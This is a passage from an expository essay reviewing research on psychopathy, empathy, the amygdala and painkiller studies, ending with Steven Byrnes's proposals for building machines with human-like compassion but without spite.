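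Psychopaths could show that altruism is a separate module only if they lacked concern for others but were otherwise much like anyone else. The usual way of identifying them doesn't guarantee this. Most researchers use Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, in which an assessor interviews the person, reads his records and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. In North America, a total of 30 out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy. Only four items directly concern feelings about others and one's own misdeeds: lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility. The rest cover traits such as charm, lying, impulsiveness and a criminal record. A prisoner with no points on those four items could still score 32, though this rarely happens because the traits tend to go together. But a group of psychopaths will differ from other prisoners in much more than concern for others.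 In *Rational, emotional, or both*, the checklist's four groups of items had contrasting links with people's choices in moral dilemmas.

Most violent offenders lash out when someone frustrates or threatens them. Psychopaths do this too, but they are also unusually likely to use violence to get something, such as money or respect. In the toy model, this second kind of violence looks like a weight of about zero on the victim's welfare rather than a negative one.

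### A mechanism that stops violence

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought that social animals such as dogs stop attacking when their opponent signals submission. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that people have a similar violence inhibition mechanism and that psychopaths lack it. According to Blair, Marsh and colleagues in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*, a sad or frightened face activates this mechanism, which arouses the body, draws attention and triggers the brain's response to threat, usually freezing.

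Suppose three-year-old Ruth hits her brother to get his toy, and he cries. The crying makes her stop, and she finds it unpleasant. After this happens a few times, she connects the unpleasant feeling with hitting, and even the thought of hitting someone puts her off. According to Blair's *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, children learn better from a victim's distress than from physical punishment because the distress occurs whenever they hurt someone. A parent can smack a child only when present, so the child may learn to fear the parent rather than to dislike hitting.

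Blair tested his theory with the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Children as young as three say talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. In a 1986 study by Larry Nucci, all the Amish teenagers said working on Sunday would be acceptable if God had made no rule against it, but more than 80 per cent said hitting would still be wrong. The presence of a victim seems to make the difference. When Judith Smetana told children about an invented offence called "dool", they treated it as a moral wrong if it made another child cry, and as a breach of convention if it only made the teacher tell someone off.

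A person without Blair's mechanism would know the rules against hitting and against talking in class, but hitting would never have become unpleasant to think about. She should therefore treat the two rules alike. Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders about both kinds of rule, and only the other offenders distinguished between them. The psychopaths also rarely mentioned the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

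But the psychopaths treated conventions as moral rules, whereas the theory suggests that people with no moral aversion would treat moral rules as conventions. The philosopher Neil Levy notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that the psychopaths tended to say no offence would be acceptable, even if someone in authority allowed it. Blair suspected that they were trying to convince him they had reformed. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood.

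In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 offenders a list of acts and asked them to pick out the ones that were wrong even without a rule against them. They told the offenders how many such acts there were, so that no one could try to seem virtuous by condemning everything. An offender's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, although his IQ and some subscores on the psychopathy checklist did. Aharoni and his colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

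Blair's prediction therefore failed in a larger and better test, but his mechanism might still exist, because a psychopath might know which acts other people consider immoral without finding them unpleasant to think about. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* gives this idea some support. In community samples, psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening someone but had little effect on their judgements about injuring someone. People can condemn injury by applying a familiar rule, while judging a threat may depend more on how bad the victim's fear seems. However, *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some people what they found acceptable and others what society would accept, and its results suggest that psychopathy affects both kinds of judgement.

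### A mechanism that produces concern

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thought that Blair's mechanism couldn't explain moral judgement even in ordinary people. We are distressed when we see earthquake victims, or a man who trips on a rock and hurts himself, but we don't conclude that anyone has done wrong. Nichols also doubted that the mechanism exists. Lorenz had assumed that animals evolved to spare their rivals for the good of the species, an idea most biologists reject. Signals of submission may serve mainly to settle rank.

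Nichols (2001), in *Mindreading and the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Altruistic Motivation*, proposed a different mechanism for altruism. His Concern Mechanism produces a feeling that motivates helping, and it requires the belief that someone is in distress, whereas Blair's mechanism needs only a sad face or a cry. This explains why leaving the room didn't satisfy many of the people who watched Elaine receive shocks. An observer who could no longer see Elaine would still believe she was in pain.

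The mechanism needs very little understanding of other minds, whereas Batson held that people feel empathic concern only if they take the other person's perspective. In a related draft, *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, Nichols points out that toddlers show concern long before they are good at this. In one study, mothers reported that at 13 to 15 months their children responded with concern to 9 per cent of the everyday distress they saw, and at around two to 25 per cent. Yet children under four usually fail a test in which a puppet called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a box and his mother moves it while he is out. They expect Maxi to look in the new place. Toddlers can show the same limitation when they try to be kind. One 13-month-old boy who saw that an adult was sad offered the adult his own favourite doll.

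Many autistic children also have difficulty with the Maxi test. In a 1992 experiment by Marian Sigman and colleagues, parents pretended to hit their fingers with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely than other children to pay attention, but just as likely to offer comfort. Psychopaths, by contrast, do as well as other adults on standard tests of perspective taking, but they hardly sweat when they see pictures of people in distress. Nichols therefore sees a double dissociation between taking someone's perspective and caring about them.

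The evidence for the autism side of this dissociation is less secure, because so few children in any group comforted their parent that the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The evidence on psychopathy relies partly on sweating, which measures arousal rather than a wish to help. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that concern is just a result of being good at reading minds, a skill that con artists use without becoming kind.

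Nichols thinks the Concern Mechanism probably has several of the features on Fodor's list. It seems to be fast and hard to suppress. A father who wants to look calm while his daughter has an injection may be unable to stop feeling for her, though Nichols admits his evidence for this is anecdotal. But separating concern from mind-reading doesn't separate it from self-interest. To do that, researchers need to know how psychopaths respond when they stand to suffer themselves.

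### Learning from punishment

Psychopaths respond unusually to threats to themselves. When a tone repeatedly comes before a loud, unpleasant noise, most people soon start to sweat at the tone, but psychopaths are slow to learn this response. When an experimenter counts down to an electric shock, other offenders sweat more as the shock gets closer, while psychopaths sweat less and start later. Blair also reports that psychopaths are poor at passive avoidance, in which people learn to respond to stimuli that bring rewards but not to those that bring punishments. None of these tasks involves a victim, so a mechanism that detects other people's distress can't explain the results.

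For this reason, Blair and his colleagues Derek Mitchell and Karina Blair gave up the violence inhibition mechanism as a complete theory. They replaced it with the integrated emotion systems model, which Levy describes in *The Psychopath*, a review of their 2005 book. In this model, the amygdala learns which things and actions have good or bad consequences, and part of the frontal lobe uses this information to choose what to do. A victim's distress is one of the bad consequences the amygdala learns from.

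Some invented numbers show how the theories differ. Suppose a child's aversion to hitting starts at zero. Each time she makes someone cry, her aversion moves a fixed fraction of the way towards how unpleasant she finds the crying. Her aversion to a hot stove grows the same way when she burns herself, and the unpleasantness of a burn is 10 for every child.

| Child | Unpleasantness of others' crying | Fraction learned each time | Aversion to hitting after five times | Aversion to the stove after five burns |
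|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Indifferent to crying | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| Slow to learn | 10 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The indifferent child fits Blair's original theory. She lacks something that affects only how she treats others, so she looks after herself as well as anyone. The slow learner grows up nearly as willing to hit people, but she also keeps touching the hot stove. The experiments with tones and shocks suggest that psychopaths resemble the slow learner, but their weak response to sad and frightened faces suggests that they are also somewhat indifferent.

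To the extent that slow learning causes psychopathy, the disorder isn't the loss of an altruism module, because a psychopath also needs that learning ability for his own sake, to recognize what will get him hurt or sent back to prison. He still wants money and status, so his selfish desires may be intact even though he is bad at protecting his own interests.

The theory also bears on whether altruistic motives need the machinery of selfish ones to develop. If children learn not to hurt people through the same system that teaches them to fear punishment, a child without this system might never learn it, even if fear of punishment seems like a selfish motive that a kind mind could do without. Blair cites a 1997 study by Jane Wootton and others that is consistent with this. Parenting that encourages empathy generally goes with less antisocial behaviour, but Wootton and her colleagues found no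 such benefit among children with the emotional traits of psychopathy.

The wider theory also has problems. Psychopaths perform normally on some tasks that involve the amygdala, such as judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. The theory's supporters replied that the fault must affect only some of the amygdala's functions, perhaps through particular chemical signals. Adult psychopaths also have trouble with tasks that depend on the frontal lobe, and this trouble is clearer in them than in children with psychopathic tendencies. Blair and his colleagues suggested that the frontal lobe develops abnormally when it receives too little input from the amygdala. Both explanations are plausible, but each was a response to results the simpler theory hadn't predicted.

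### Missing or unused

Psychopaths may have the capacity for empathy but seldom use it. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and a control group. *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, a press release reposted by TherapyToronto, explains that participants watched film clips in which one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers first asked them to watch the clips as they would a favourite film, and later to try to feel what the people in the clips were feeling. Finally, participants had their own hands touched in similar ways to show which brain regions responded to their own experience.

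When people in the control group just watched, many of the same brain regions became active as when someone touched their own hands. The psychopathic offenders showed much less of this overlap, but when they tried to empathise, their responses rose close to those of the control group.

McAuliffe's meta-analysis suggests that most people feel concern without prompting, but psychopathic offenders may need to be prompted. If so, they have a mechanism for empathy that can work, but may lack whatever normally activates it. Psychopathy therefore wouldn't show what a mind is like without that mechanism.

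Brain activity is a weak guide to concern, though. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* cautions that the evidence from Meffert's experiment is purely neural. An offender who follows an instruction to imagine a slap may activate the regions that respond to slaps and still not mind that someone else was slapped. He might use this ability to work out what would hurt a victim most. To show that the instruction had made him care, the researchers would have had to give him a chance to help.

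A larger experiment from the same year had a less hopeful result. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy (2013)*, Jean Decety and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners with low, medium or high psychopathy scores while they looked at pictures of painful injuries. When prisoners with high scores imagined the injury happening to themselves, their brains responded much as other people's do. When prisoners imagined it happening to someone else, those who scored higher on the emotional part of the checklist had weaker activity in the amygdala and insula.

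Among the high scorers, those with higher emotional scores also tended to show more activity in the ventral striatum when they imagined someone else in pain. This region responds to rewards, so some of them may have enjoyed the thought, which would be closer to spite than to indifference. But the ventral striatum also responds to other things, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone would give something up to see another person hurt.

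The two experiments used different instructions and pictures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Meffert's participants saw touches that they later felt on their own hands, which may have made it easier to share the experience. Her study also included only 18 psychopathic offenders, too few to show that their responses had become fully normal. Together, the experiments suggest that deliberate effort can restore some of a psychopath's response to other people's pain in some situations, but it is unknown whether it restores any concern for them.

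### From psychopaths to kidney donors

In a 2014 study, Abigail Marsh, who had worked with Blair on psychopathy, and her colleagues compared 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala on average, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. This stronger response was associated with better recognition of fear. Earlier studies had found the opposite in psychopaths, including a smaller and less responsive amygdala. Marsh and her colleagues suggested that people vary along a continuum of caring, with psychopaths near the low end and these donors near the high end.

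Sonne and Gash propose a similar scale, from extreme selfishness to extreme selflessness. They think the population forms a hump-shaped curve along this scale, with most people near the middle, and that culture or training can shift the whole curve in either direction.

Later work on kidney donors suggests what such a scale might measure. Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and others reported in 2017 that donors' generosity declines much less with social distance than other people's does. Donors differ from other people mainly in how they treat strangers. In a 2023 brain-imaging study, Shawn Rhoads, Marsh and colleagues found no sign that donors have to overcome selfish impulses to be so generous. The donors differed in brain regions that seemed to represent how much they valued another person's welfare, including the amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate cortex. This looks like the toy model with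 a higher weight on strangers, and it doesn't support the idea that a strong altruistic system overrides a selfish one.

Donors with a larger amygdala give more to strangers, and the women from Namaqualand with damage to the basolateral amygdala give less. But these women aren't psychopaths, and most of them stayed generous to the people closest to them. Losing much of the amygdala can evidently make someone less generous to strangers without making her callous.

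### How reliable are the amygdala findings?

The proposed scale depends on psychopaths having an unusual amygdala, and the evidence for this is weaker than it once seemed. A 2022 systematic review by Philip Deming, Mickela Heilicher and Michael Koenigs covered more than a hundred brain-imaging studies of adults and young people. Most of the studies found no relation between psychopathy and the amygdala. Null results were especially common in the studies with more statistical power, which should have been the most likely to detect a real and sizeable effect.

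Reviews had also exaggerated how consistently psychopaths' brains differ from other people's. In 2021 Jarkko Jalava and colleagues compared studies of brain structure in psychopathy with the reviews that summarised them. Null results made up a much smaller share of the findings in the reviews than in the original studies.

Recent work on brain structure doesn't support the simple picture of a missing moral mechanism. In 2025 Peter Pieperhoff and colleagues compared 39 men with psychopathy with matched controls. Smaller volumes in many brain regions were most clearly linked to the part of the psychopathy checklist that covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Links to the emotional and interpersonal part, which includes callousness, were weaker and less consistent. Any difference between these men's brains and other people's may have more to do with poor self-control than with a lack of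 concern for others.

A change in generosity doesn't have to involve the amygdala, since Hu's gamma currents over the frontal and parietal lobes seem to have made ordinary people slightly more generous. How generous someone is may therefore depend on several mechanisms, just as running speed depends on the heart, legs and training.

Sonne and Gash unintentionally illustrate this when they cite a 1975 study of children in six cultures. Every child in the Kenyan group behaved altruistically or helpfully, compared with 8 per cent of the American children. The children in the more helpful groups tended to have chores at home. The American children would fall near the selfish end of a scale of behaviour, but hardly anyone would conclude that most of them were close to being psychopaths.

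The scale also has no obvious place for spite. It runs from caring only about oneself to caring a great deal about others, so in the toy model it starts at a weight of zero. Ruth's weight on Tom is well above zero, but her weight on the man whose tyres she let down is negative. Averaging the two might put her in the middle of the scale, next to someone who has never done a stranger a favour or held a grudge.

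## Whether dulling one's own pain dulls concern for others

Psychopaths tend to respond weakly both to threats against themselves and to other people's distress, perhaps because both responses rely on some of the same mental processes. If people's concern for others reuses their aversion to their own pain, a designer trying to build a kind machine might make it less kind by leaving out that aversion because it seems only self-protective.

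Concern for others could depend on one's own pain in two ways. An adult who sees someone get hurt may use her own pain system at that moment. Or a child may need to feel pain before she can start caring about other people's, even if she could later care without feeling it. Experiments with painkillers test the first possibility. Evidence on the second comes from people who have never been able to feel pain.

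### A sham painkiller

Seeing someone in pain usually activates the anterior insula, in a deep fold at the side of the brain, and the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the brain's inner surface. Both regions also respond to one's own pain, but they respond to many other events that catch people's attention too, so the overlap alone doesn't show that people use their pain system to empathise. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) therefore reduced people's own pain to see whether their response to someone else's pain would also fall.

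The experimenters used placebo analgesia, the drop in pain that people often feel after taking an inert pill they believe is a painkiller. A doctor gave half the participants such a pill and described it as expensive and highly effective. The experimenters then secretly turned down the shocks so that the pill would seem to work. The control group had no such treatment. In the scanner, participants received shocks to the hand, some painful and some not. On other trials, they saw the face of a woman they had met earlier, who seemed to be getting the same kinds of shock beside the scanner. She was working with the experimenters and received none. Participants knew she hadn't taken the pill.

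The final analysis of this experiment included 102 participants. In a second experiment, without scans, all 50 participants took the sham painkiller. Half also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for opioids, including the opioids the body makes to relieve its own pain. The other half took a second inert pill. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations.

| Response to painful shocks | Sham painkiller, compared with no treatment | Naltrexone added, compared with inert pill added |
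|---|---|---|
| Rating of own pain | 0.79 lower | 0.62 higher |
| Rating of the woman's pain | 0.52 lower | 0.70 higher |
| Own unpleasant feeling while watching her | 0.44 lower | 0.63 higher |
| Activity in the two regions, own shocks | 0.46 lower | no scan |
| Activity in the two regions, her shocks | 0.40 lower | no scan |

People who felt less pain themselves also thought the woman felt less and minded it less, and naltrexone reversed all three effects. Rütgen and colleagues acknowledge that naltrexone may have changed empathy only indirectly, by bringing back the participants' own pain.

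It is less clear that the participants cared less about her. They judged her pain and reported how unpleasant their own feelings were, and the second answer is closer to a measure of personal distress than of empathic concern. Suppose Ruth hardly feels an injection. She may tell Tom that his won't hurt, and stay calm while he has it. She cares about him as much as ever, but she has used her own experience as evidence about his. The participants may have done the same, even though they knew the woman hadn't taken the pill.

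The researchers also excluded ten of the 60 people in the first experiment's sham painkiller group because the pill didn't work on them, but they didn't screen the control group in a comparable way. People who are easily persuaded that a pill works may also be more willing to give the answers they think an experimenter wants. The second experiment is better in this respect because both groups heard the same story about the painkiller and went through the same screening.

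If people understand an injury to someone else's hand by imagining it in their own, then numbing their own hand should reduce their response. In later work from the same laboratory, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) tested this with a sham painkilling gel and found no such reduction, as they report in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*. So feeling pain and seeing others in pain may share something about how bad pain feels, but probably not where it hurts. The shared part may not be specific to pain. In *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect* (Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues, 2021), also from that laboratory, a sham painkiller also changed how people experienced unpleasant touch.

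### Squeezing to spare someone shocks

Helping is a better test of concern than ratings. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, gave a sham painkiller to 45 people and compared them with 45 who did not get it. Each participant made 75 choices about a stranger who was supposedly about to receive six very painful shocks. Each time, the participant could rest, or squeeze a handgrip at 30 to 70 per cent of full strength to spare the stranger one to five of the shocks. If a participant agreed to squeeze and fell short, the stranger would supposedly get ten shocks. The stranger was actually working with the experimenters and received none.

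The sham painkiller reduced participants' own pain but had little effect on helping. Those who took it chose to squeeze less often than other participants when squeezing would spare the stranger one shock, but the groups didn't reliably differ when it would spare two or more. The sham painkiller group also squeezed with about 2 per cent less force (0.43 compared with 0.44 on the researchers' scale), but only one of two analyses detected this.

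The pill could produce this pattern by making participants care slightly less about the stranger's welfare. Suppose a participant rates the burden of a squeeze at 5 and the value of sparing the stranger each shock at 6. She will squeeze to spare one shock. If the pill lowers that value to 4, she will rest when only one shock is at stake but still squeeze to spare two. But she would need to spare more shocks to justify a harder squeeze, so the groups should also have differed at two or three shocks when the squeeze was hard. The researchers found no reliable sign of this. They suggest instead that people feel a strong moral duty to help when they can prevent a lot of pain, and that the pill affects them only when the duty is less clear.

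The pill might also have made people less willing to exert themselves for anyone. To check this, the researchers had participants squeeze once for a bonus of their own, and found no difference between the groups. But a single squeeze is a weak test of self-interest. Lockwood's patients with vmPFC damage made 75 choices for themselves, a much better measure.

The earlier effect on empathy didn't reappear. The groups' ratings of the other person's pain, and of their own unpleasant feelings about it, differed by only 0.04 to 0.15 standard deviations. The pill reduced people's own pain with almost no measured change in their response to someone else's, which suggests a dissociation. But with 45 people in each group, the true difference in empathy could have been as large as in 2015.

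In an exploratory analysis, Hartmann and colleagues found that people who rated their own shocks as less painful also rated another person's shocks as less unpleasant to watch. Those who found watching less unpleasant helped slightly less (a correlation of 0.22). The researchers conclude that the sham painkiller reduced helping by dulling this shared feeling. But some people may give low ratings on both scales whatever they feel. Participants' ratings of their own pain also had almost no correlation with how much they helped (0.03), so there was hardly any overall effect for shared feeling to explain.

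The researchers had allowed in advance that helping might increase instead, which was also a reasonable prediction. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* points out that sharing someone's pain can arouse concern, but can also cause personal distress that gets in the way of helping. For example, a nurse who winces at every wound may be worse at dressing them, and her patients might be better off if a painkiller reduced only her distress.

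### Naltrexone without a sham painkiller

Placebo analgesia depends on what people believe, so their beliefs might also explain its effects on empathy. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to avoid this problem by giving naltrexone alone. Their 35 participants each took naltrexone on one visit and an inert pill on the other. Participants thought both pills were meant to improve the brain scans. The researchers predicted that blocking the body's own opioids would worsen participants' pain and increase their empathy.

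Instead, participants on naltrexone rated their own shocks 0.43 standard deviations less painful and found another person's shocks 0.36 standard deviations less unpleasant to watch. Their ratings of that person's pain fell by 0.21, which could be due to chance. The drug had no detectable effect on how long they could keep a hand in cold water. Earlier studies of naltrexone alone were inconsistent too, with some reporting more pain and others less or no change.

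A person's own pain and her discomfort at someone else's therefore changed together again, this time in a direction nobody expected. Participants could hardly have produced that result by trying to please the experimenters. But small, unpredicted effects need to be replicated, and technical problems made the scans unusable. Braunstein and colleagues add that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated.

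*ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* (Vecchio and De Pascalis, 2021) links a sham painkiller to reductions in both people's own pain and the pain they perceive in others. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* describes a similar effect of hypnosis. Both methods work through suggestion, so the doubt about beliefs remains.

### Paracetamol

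Paracetamol, or acetaminophen, is a common non-opioid painkiller. In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way reported two double-blind experiments in which people took paracetamol or a placebo and read about others in physical or emotional pain. Paracetamol reduced empathy for both kinds of pain. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* (Tully and Petrinovic, 2016) relates this result to the theory that empathy uses the same processes as first-hand experience.

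The same team later found that the drug also dulls people's response to good news. In *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019), 59 students took 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol and 55 took a placebo. At least an hour later, they read four short stories with happy endings, such as one about a man whose girlfriend accepts his proposal on a hike. Students on paracetamol took less pleasure in the stories, by about 0.67 standard deviations, and reported less warmth, tenderness and compassion towards the characters, by about 0.65. They also rated the characters as less happy, but only by about 0.3, which could be due to chance.

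Warmth and compassion are much closer to empathic concern than the unpleasant feelings in the placebo studies, so these results are better evidence that a painkiller can reduce concern. But they are weaker evidence that it does so by reducing one's own pain, because nobody in the stories was suffering, and paracetamol may blunt many emotional reactions, including reactions to pain. It didn't change the students' general mood, so low mood doesn't explain the results. About 62 per cent of the students guessed correctly which drink they'd had, but adjusting for their guesses made little difference.

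*A Social Analgesic?* uses unpublished data from the second of the 2016 experiments, so it isn't an independent replication. Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues wrote in a 2025 conference abstract, *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy*, that it was still unknown whether the effect extends to nociceptive pain, which comes from harm to the body.

### The same region with different patterns

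Some researchers deny that one's own pain and observed pain share a representation. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues found in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016) that the two have different fine-grained patterns of brain activity. This is compatible with both activating the same region, because a traditional analysis tests whether average activity in a region rises, while a pattern analysis identifies which small patches within it respond most. In this invented example, the region has four patches, and the numbers show how much activity rises in each.

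| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Someone else's pain | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The average rises by 2 in both cases, so the region would count as shared in a traditional analysis. But the patches that respond most to one's own pain respond least to someone else's. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* raises this objection and a milder one, that the region may represent something general, such as arousal or unpleasantness, rather than pain.

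But different patterns of brain activity don't show that the underlying brain processes are completely separate. We would expect some difference, because people rarely mistake another person's injury for their own. A scan could also miss a small group of neurons that responds both to one's own pain and to other people's. If that group produces the feeling that something bad is happening, silencing it could weaken both responses.

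Rütgen and colleagues cite evidence that patients with damage to the anterior insula have less empathy for pain, which suggests that people need this region to empathise. But such damage destroys every pattern in the tissue at once, so researchers can't use it to tell whether feeling pain and empathising with it share one mechanism or rely on two neighbouring ones.

The placebo experiments have a similar limitation. A sham painkiller may change two separate systems, either because both have opioid receptors or because one influences the other, so a shared effect doesn't show that they are a single system. Even an influence would cause trouble for a designer, though, because safely removing an unwanted motive requires that the wanted one can operate without its machinery.

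### Cells that respond to both kinds of pain

*Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from individual cells in that brain region. Some cells responded both when a laser caused the rat pain and when the rat watched another receive shocks to the feet. Most of these cells didn't respond to a tone that the rat had learned to fear, so they weren't just signalling that something frightening was happening.

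The researchers also trained a computer program to estimate, from the cells' activity, how strong a shock the other rat was getting. The same program could then estimate how much pain the laser was causing the rat itself. The cells' activity in the two situations must therefore have had more in common than an equal average.

When the researchers deactivated the region, rats froze less while watching another rat receive shocks. They froze as much as before when they heard the tone, so they could still freeze and be afraid for themselves. This is causal evidence that the region contributes to a rat's response to another's pain. But the tone wasn't painful, so the comparison doesn't show whether deactivation also dulled the rats' own pain. Deactivation also affected every cell in the region, not just those that respond to both kinds of pain.

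Freezing is also quite different from concern. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* argues that rats catch an emotion from each other rather than copying movements. Rats tend to freeze more when they see a companion freeze more, but not at the same moments, and they don't copy its jumps when it is shocked. A rat that catches another's fear resembles an observer in personal distress, who may want only to get away. So if human brains have similar cells, removing them might make people calmer around suffering without making them less kind.

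### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can injure themselves badly without feeling it, but according to *Pain suffering and the self*, they experience distress when they see pictures of bodily damage. This suggests that children don't have to feel pain before they can respond to other people's. *Walking a fine line* describes a study in which Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of patients with the condition while showing them other people in pain. The patients' anterior insula and midcingulate cortex became active, as they did in people who can feel pain. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also had more activity in the vmPFC and anterior cingulate cortex.

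So people don't seem to need to have felt pain themselves to develop an emotional response to other people's pain. In someone who has never felt pain, activity in those two regions can't reproduce a past experience of it. The activity may represent something more general, such as the importance of what the person is seeing.

People who can feel pain may still use their own pain when they empathise, just as sighted people use their eyes even though a person born blind can learn to find her way around by touch and sound. According to the paper on hypnosis, people with congenital insensitivity to pain also recruited extra prefrontal regions. They may work out by reasoning what others feel, and become upset as a result. Concern could then develop without pain, even if removing pain from an ordinary adult would weaken the concern she already had.

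Lacking an experience may affect how accurately people empathise more than whether they care. Rütgen and colleagues cite patients who can't feel one kind of pleasant touch and who misjudge how it feels to others. The toddler who offered a sad adult his own doll was also concerned, but he misjudged what would comfort the adult. A machine without pain might want people to be well and still misjudge what hurts them. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has a related worry about machines that lack a human emotion. The people in Danziger's scans had at least grown up among others who cried, complained and explained what hurt.

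They had also been through many other bad experiences. Someone who can't feel a burn can still be frightened, lonely or disappointed, and she may draw on those feelings when she sees someone else get burned. Her case suggests that kindness can develop without physical pain, but not that it could develop in someone who had never minded anything that happened to her.

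## Proposals to give machines human kindness without human spite

Several researchers have suggested which human motives a machine should have or lack. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed the idea in the most detail. He has changed his mind about whether kindness and spite have separate circuits.

Byrnes focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what people can do, and specifically on AGI that learns roughly as the brain does. He doesn't expect today's large language models to develop into it. If he is wrong about this, his theory of the brain has little bearing on AI safety, according to an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk.

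### Drives as a reward function

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience to understand the world and make plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, hardly learns. Genes specify its circuits, including the innate drives, which act as the brain's reward function.

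What a person wants depends on learning. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so now seems good as an end in itself. But a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting rewards. If Tom's wellbeing stopped feeling rewarding to Ruth, she would eventually stop wanting it.

Ruth's idea of Tom is a pattern of activity that her cortex learned. Her genes can't have specified that pattern in advance, so it is hard to see how an innate circuit could respond to Tom's feelings. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of a series that Byrnes began in 2022, suggests that the brain uses predictors trained on the person's own feelings. One predictor might learn which thoughts go with being punched in the stomach and signal a cringe. When Ruth sees someone punch Tom, some of the same thoughts are active, so the predictor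 sends a weaker signal. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and can lead to cruelty as well as kindness.

The general division has some support. Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if most of the brain's detailed evolved design were in those regions. There is much less evidence for particular social circuits, and Byrnes calls his examples speculative.

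### From two circuits to one

In 2022 Byrnes guessed that human social instincts are "at least partly modular". He thought jealousy and schadenfreude (pleasure at another person's misfortune) came from one innate circuit and compassion for friends from a different one, and said he would be surprised if the two overlapped much. If they don't, a designer might turn jealousy down, perhaps to zero, and compassion up, perhaps beyond the human range.

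He immediately raised a doubt about this. A sense of fairness may grow from the same innate reactions as jealousy. A child who resents her brother getting the bigger slice of cake may later object to unequal slices in general. A machine that had never felt that resentment might have no motive of its own to care about fairness.

By 2024 he had a different picture. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a single "compassion / spite circuit". The circuit responds to how pleased or displeased another person seems, and responds more strongly the more important that person feels at the moment. A setting that runs from friend to enemy determines whether the response is pleasant or unpleasant. As a rough formula:

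reward = setting × importance × other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose Tom is in pain, which counts as −3, and his importance to Ruth is 2. If her setting for him is 1, seeing him gives her a reward of −6, and she will want his pain to stop. If her setting is −1, the reward is 6, and she will enjoy his pain.

This is close to the toy model, in which the sign of one weight determined whether a person was kind or spiteful. But that weight acted when the person made a choice, whereas Byrnes's setting acts on rewards, which change the person's desires later through learning. If a designer changed the setting in a trained machine, its old desires might therefore take time to fade.

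If the same cells produce compassion and spite, a designer can't remove spite alone by deleting cells, contrary to the 2022 guess. Rats may show whether one can exist without the other. In a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. Byrnes looked for evidence on whether rats also go out of their way to hurt rats they hate, beyond their stereotyped threats and attacks, and found none either way. He allows that rodents may have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

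### Four rewards

*Social drives 1* sorts the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, based on whether the circuit is set to "friend" or "enemy" and whether the other person is thinking about you at that moment.

| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want my friends to be happy | Approval Reward: I want my friends to like and admire me |
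| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with my enemies |

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) applies this scheme to machines and explains that the same innate circuits produce both sympathy and approval rewards, in two kinds of everyday situation. If Ruth notices Tom across the street, her reward depends on how he seems to feel. If he catches her eye, he is thinking about her, so she learns to want him to be pleased with her. Schadenfreude and provocation are paired in the same way.

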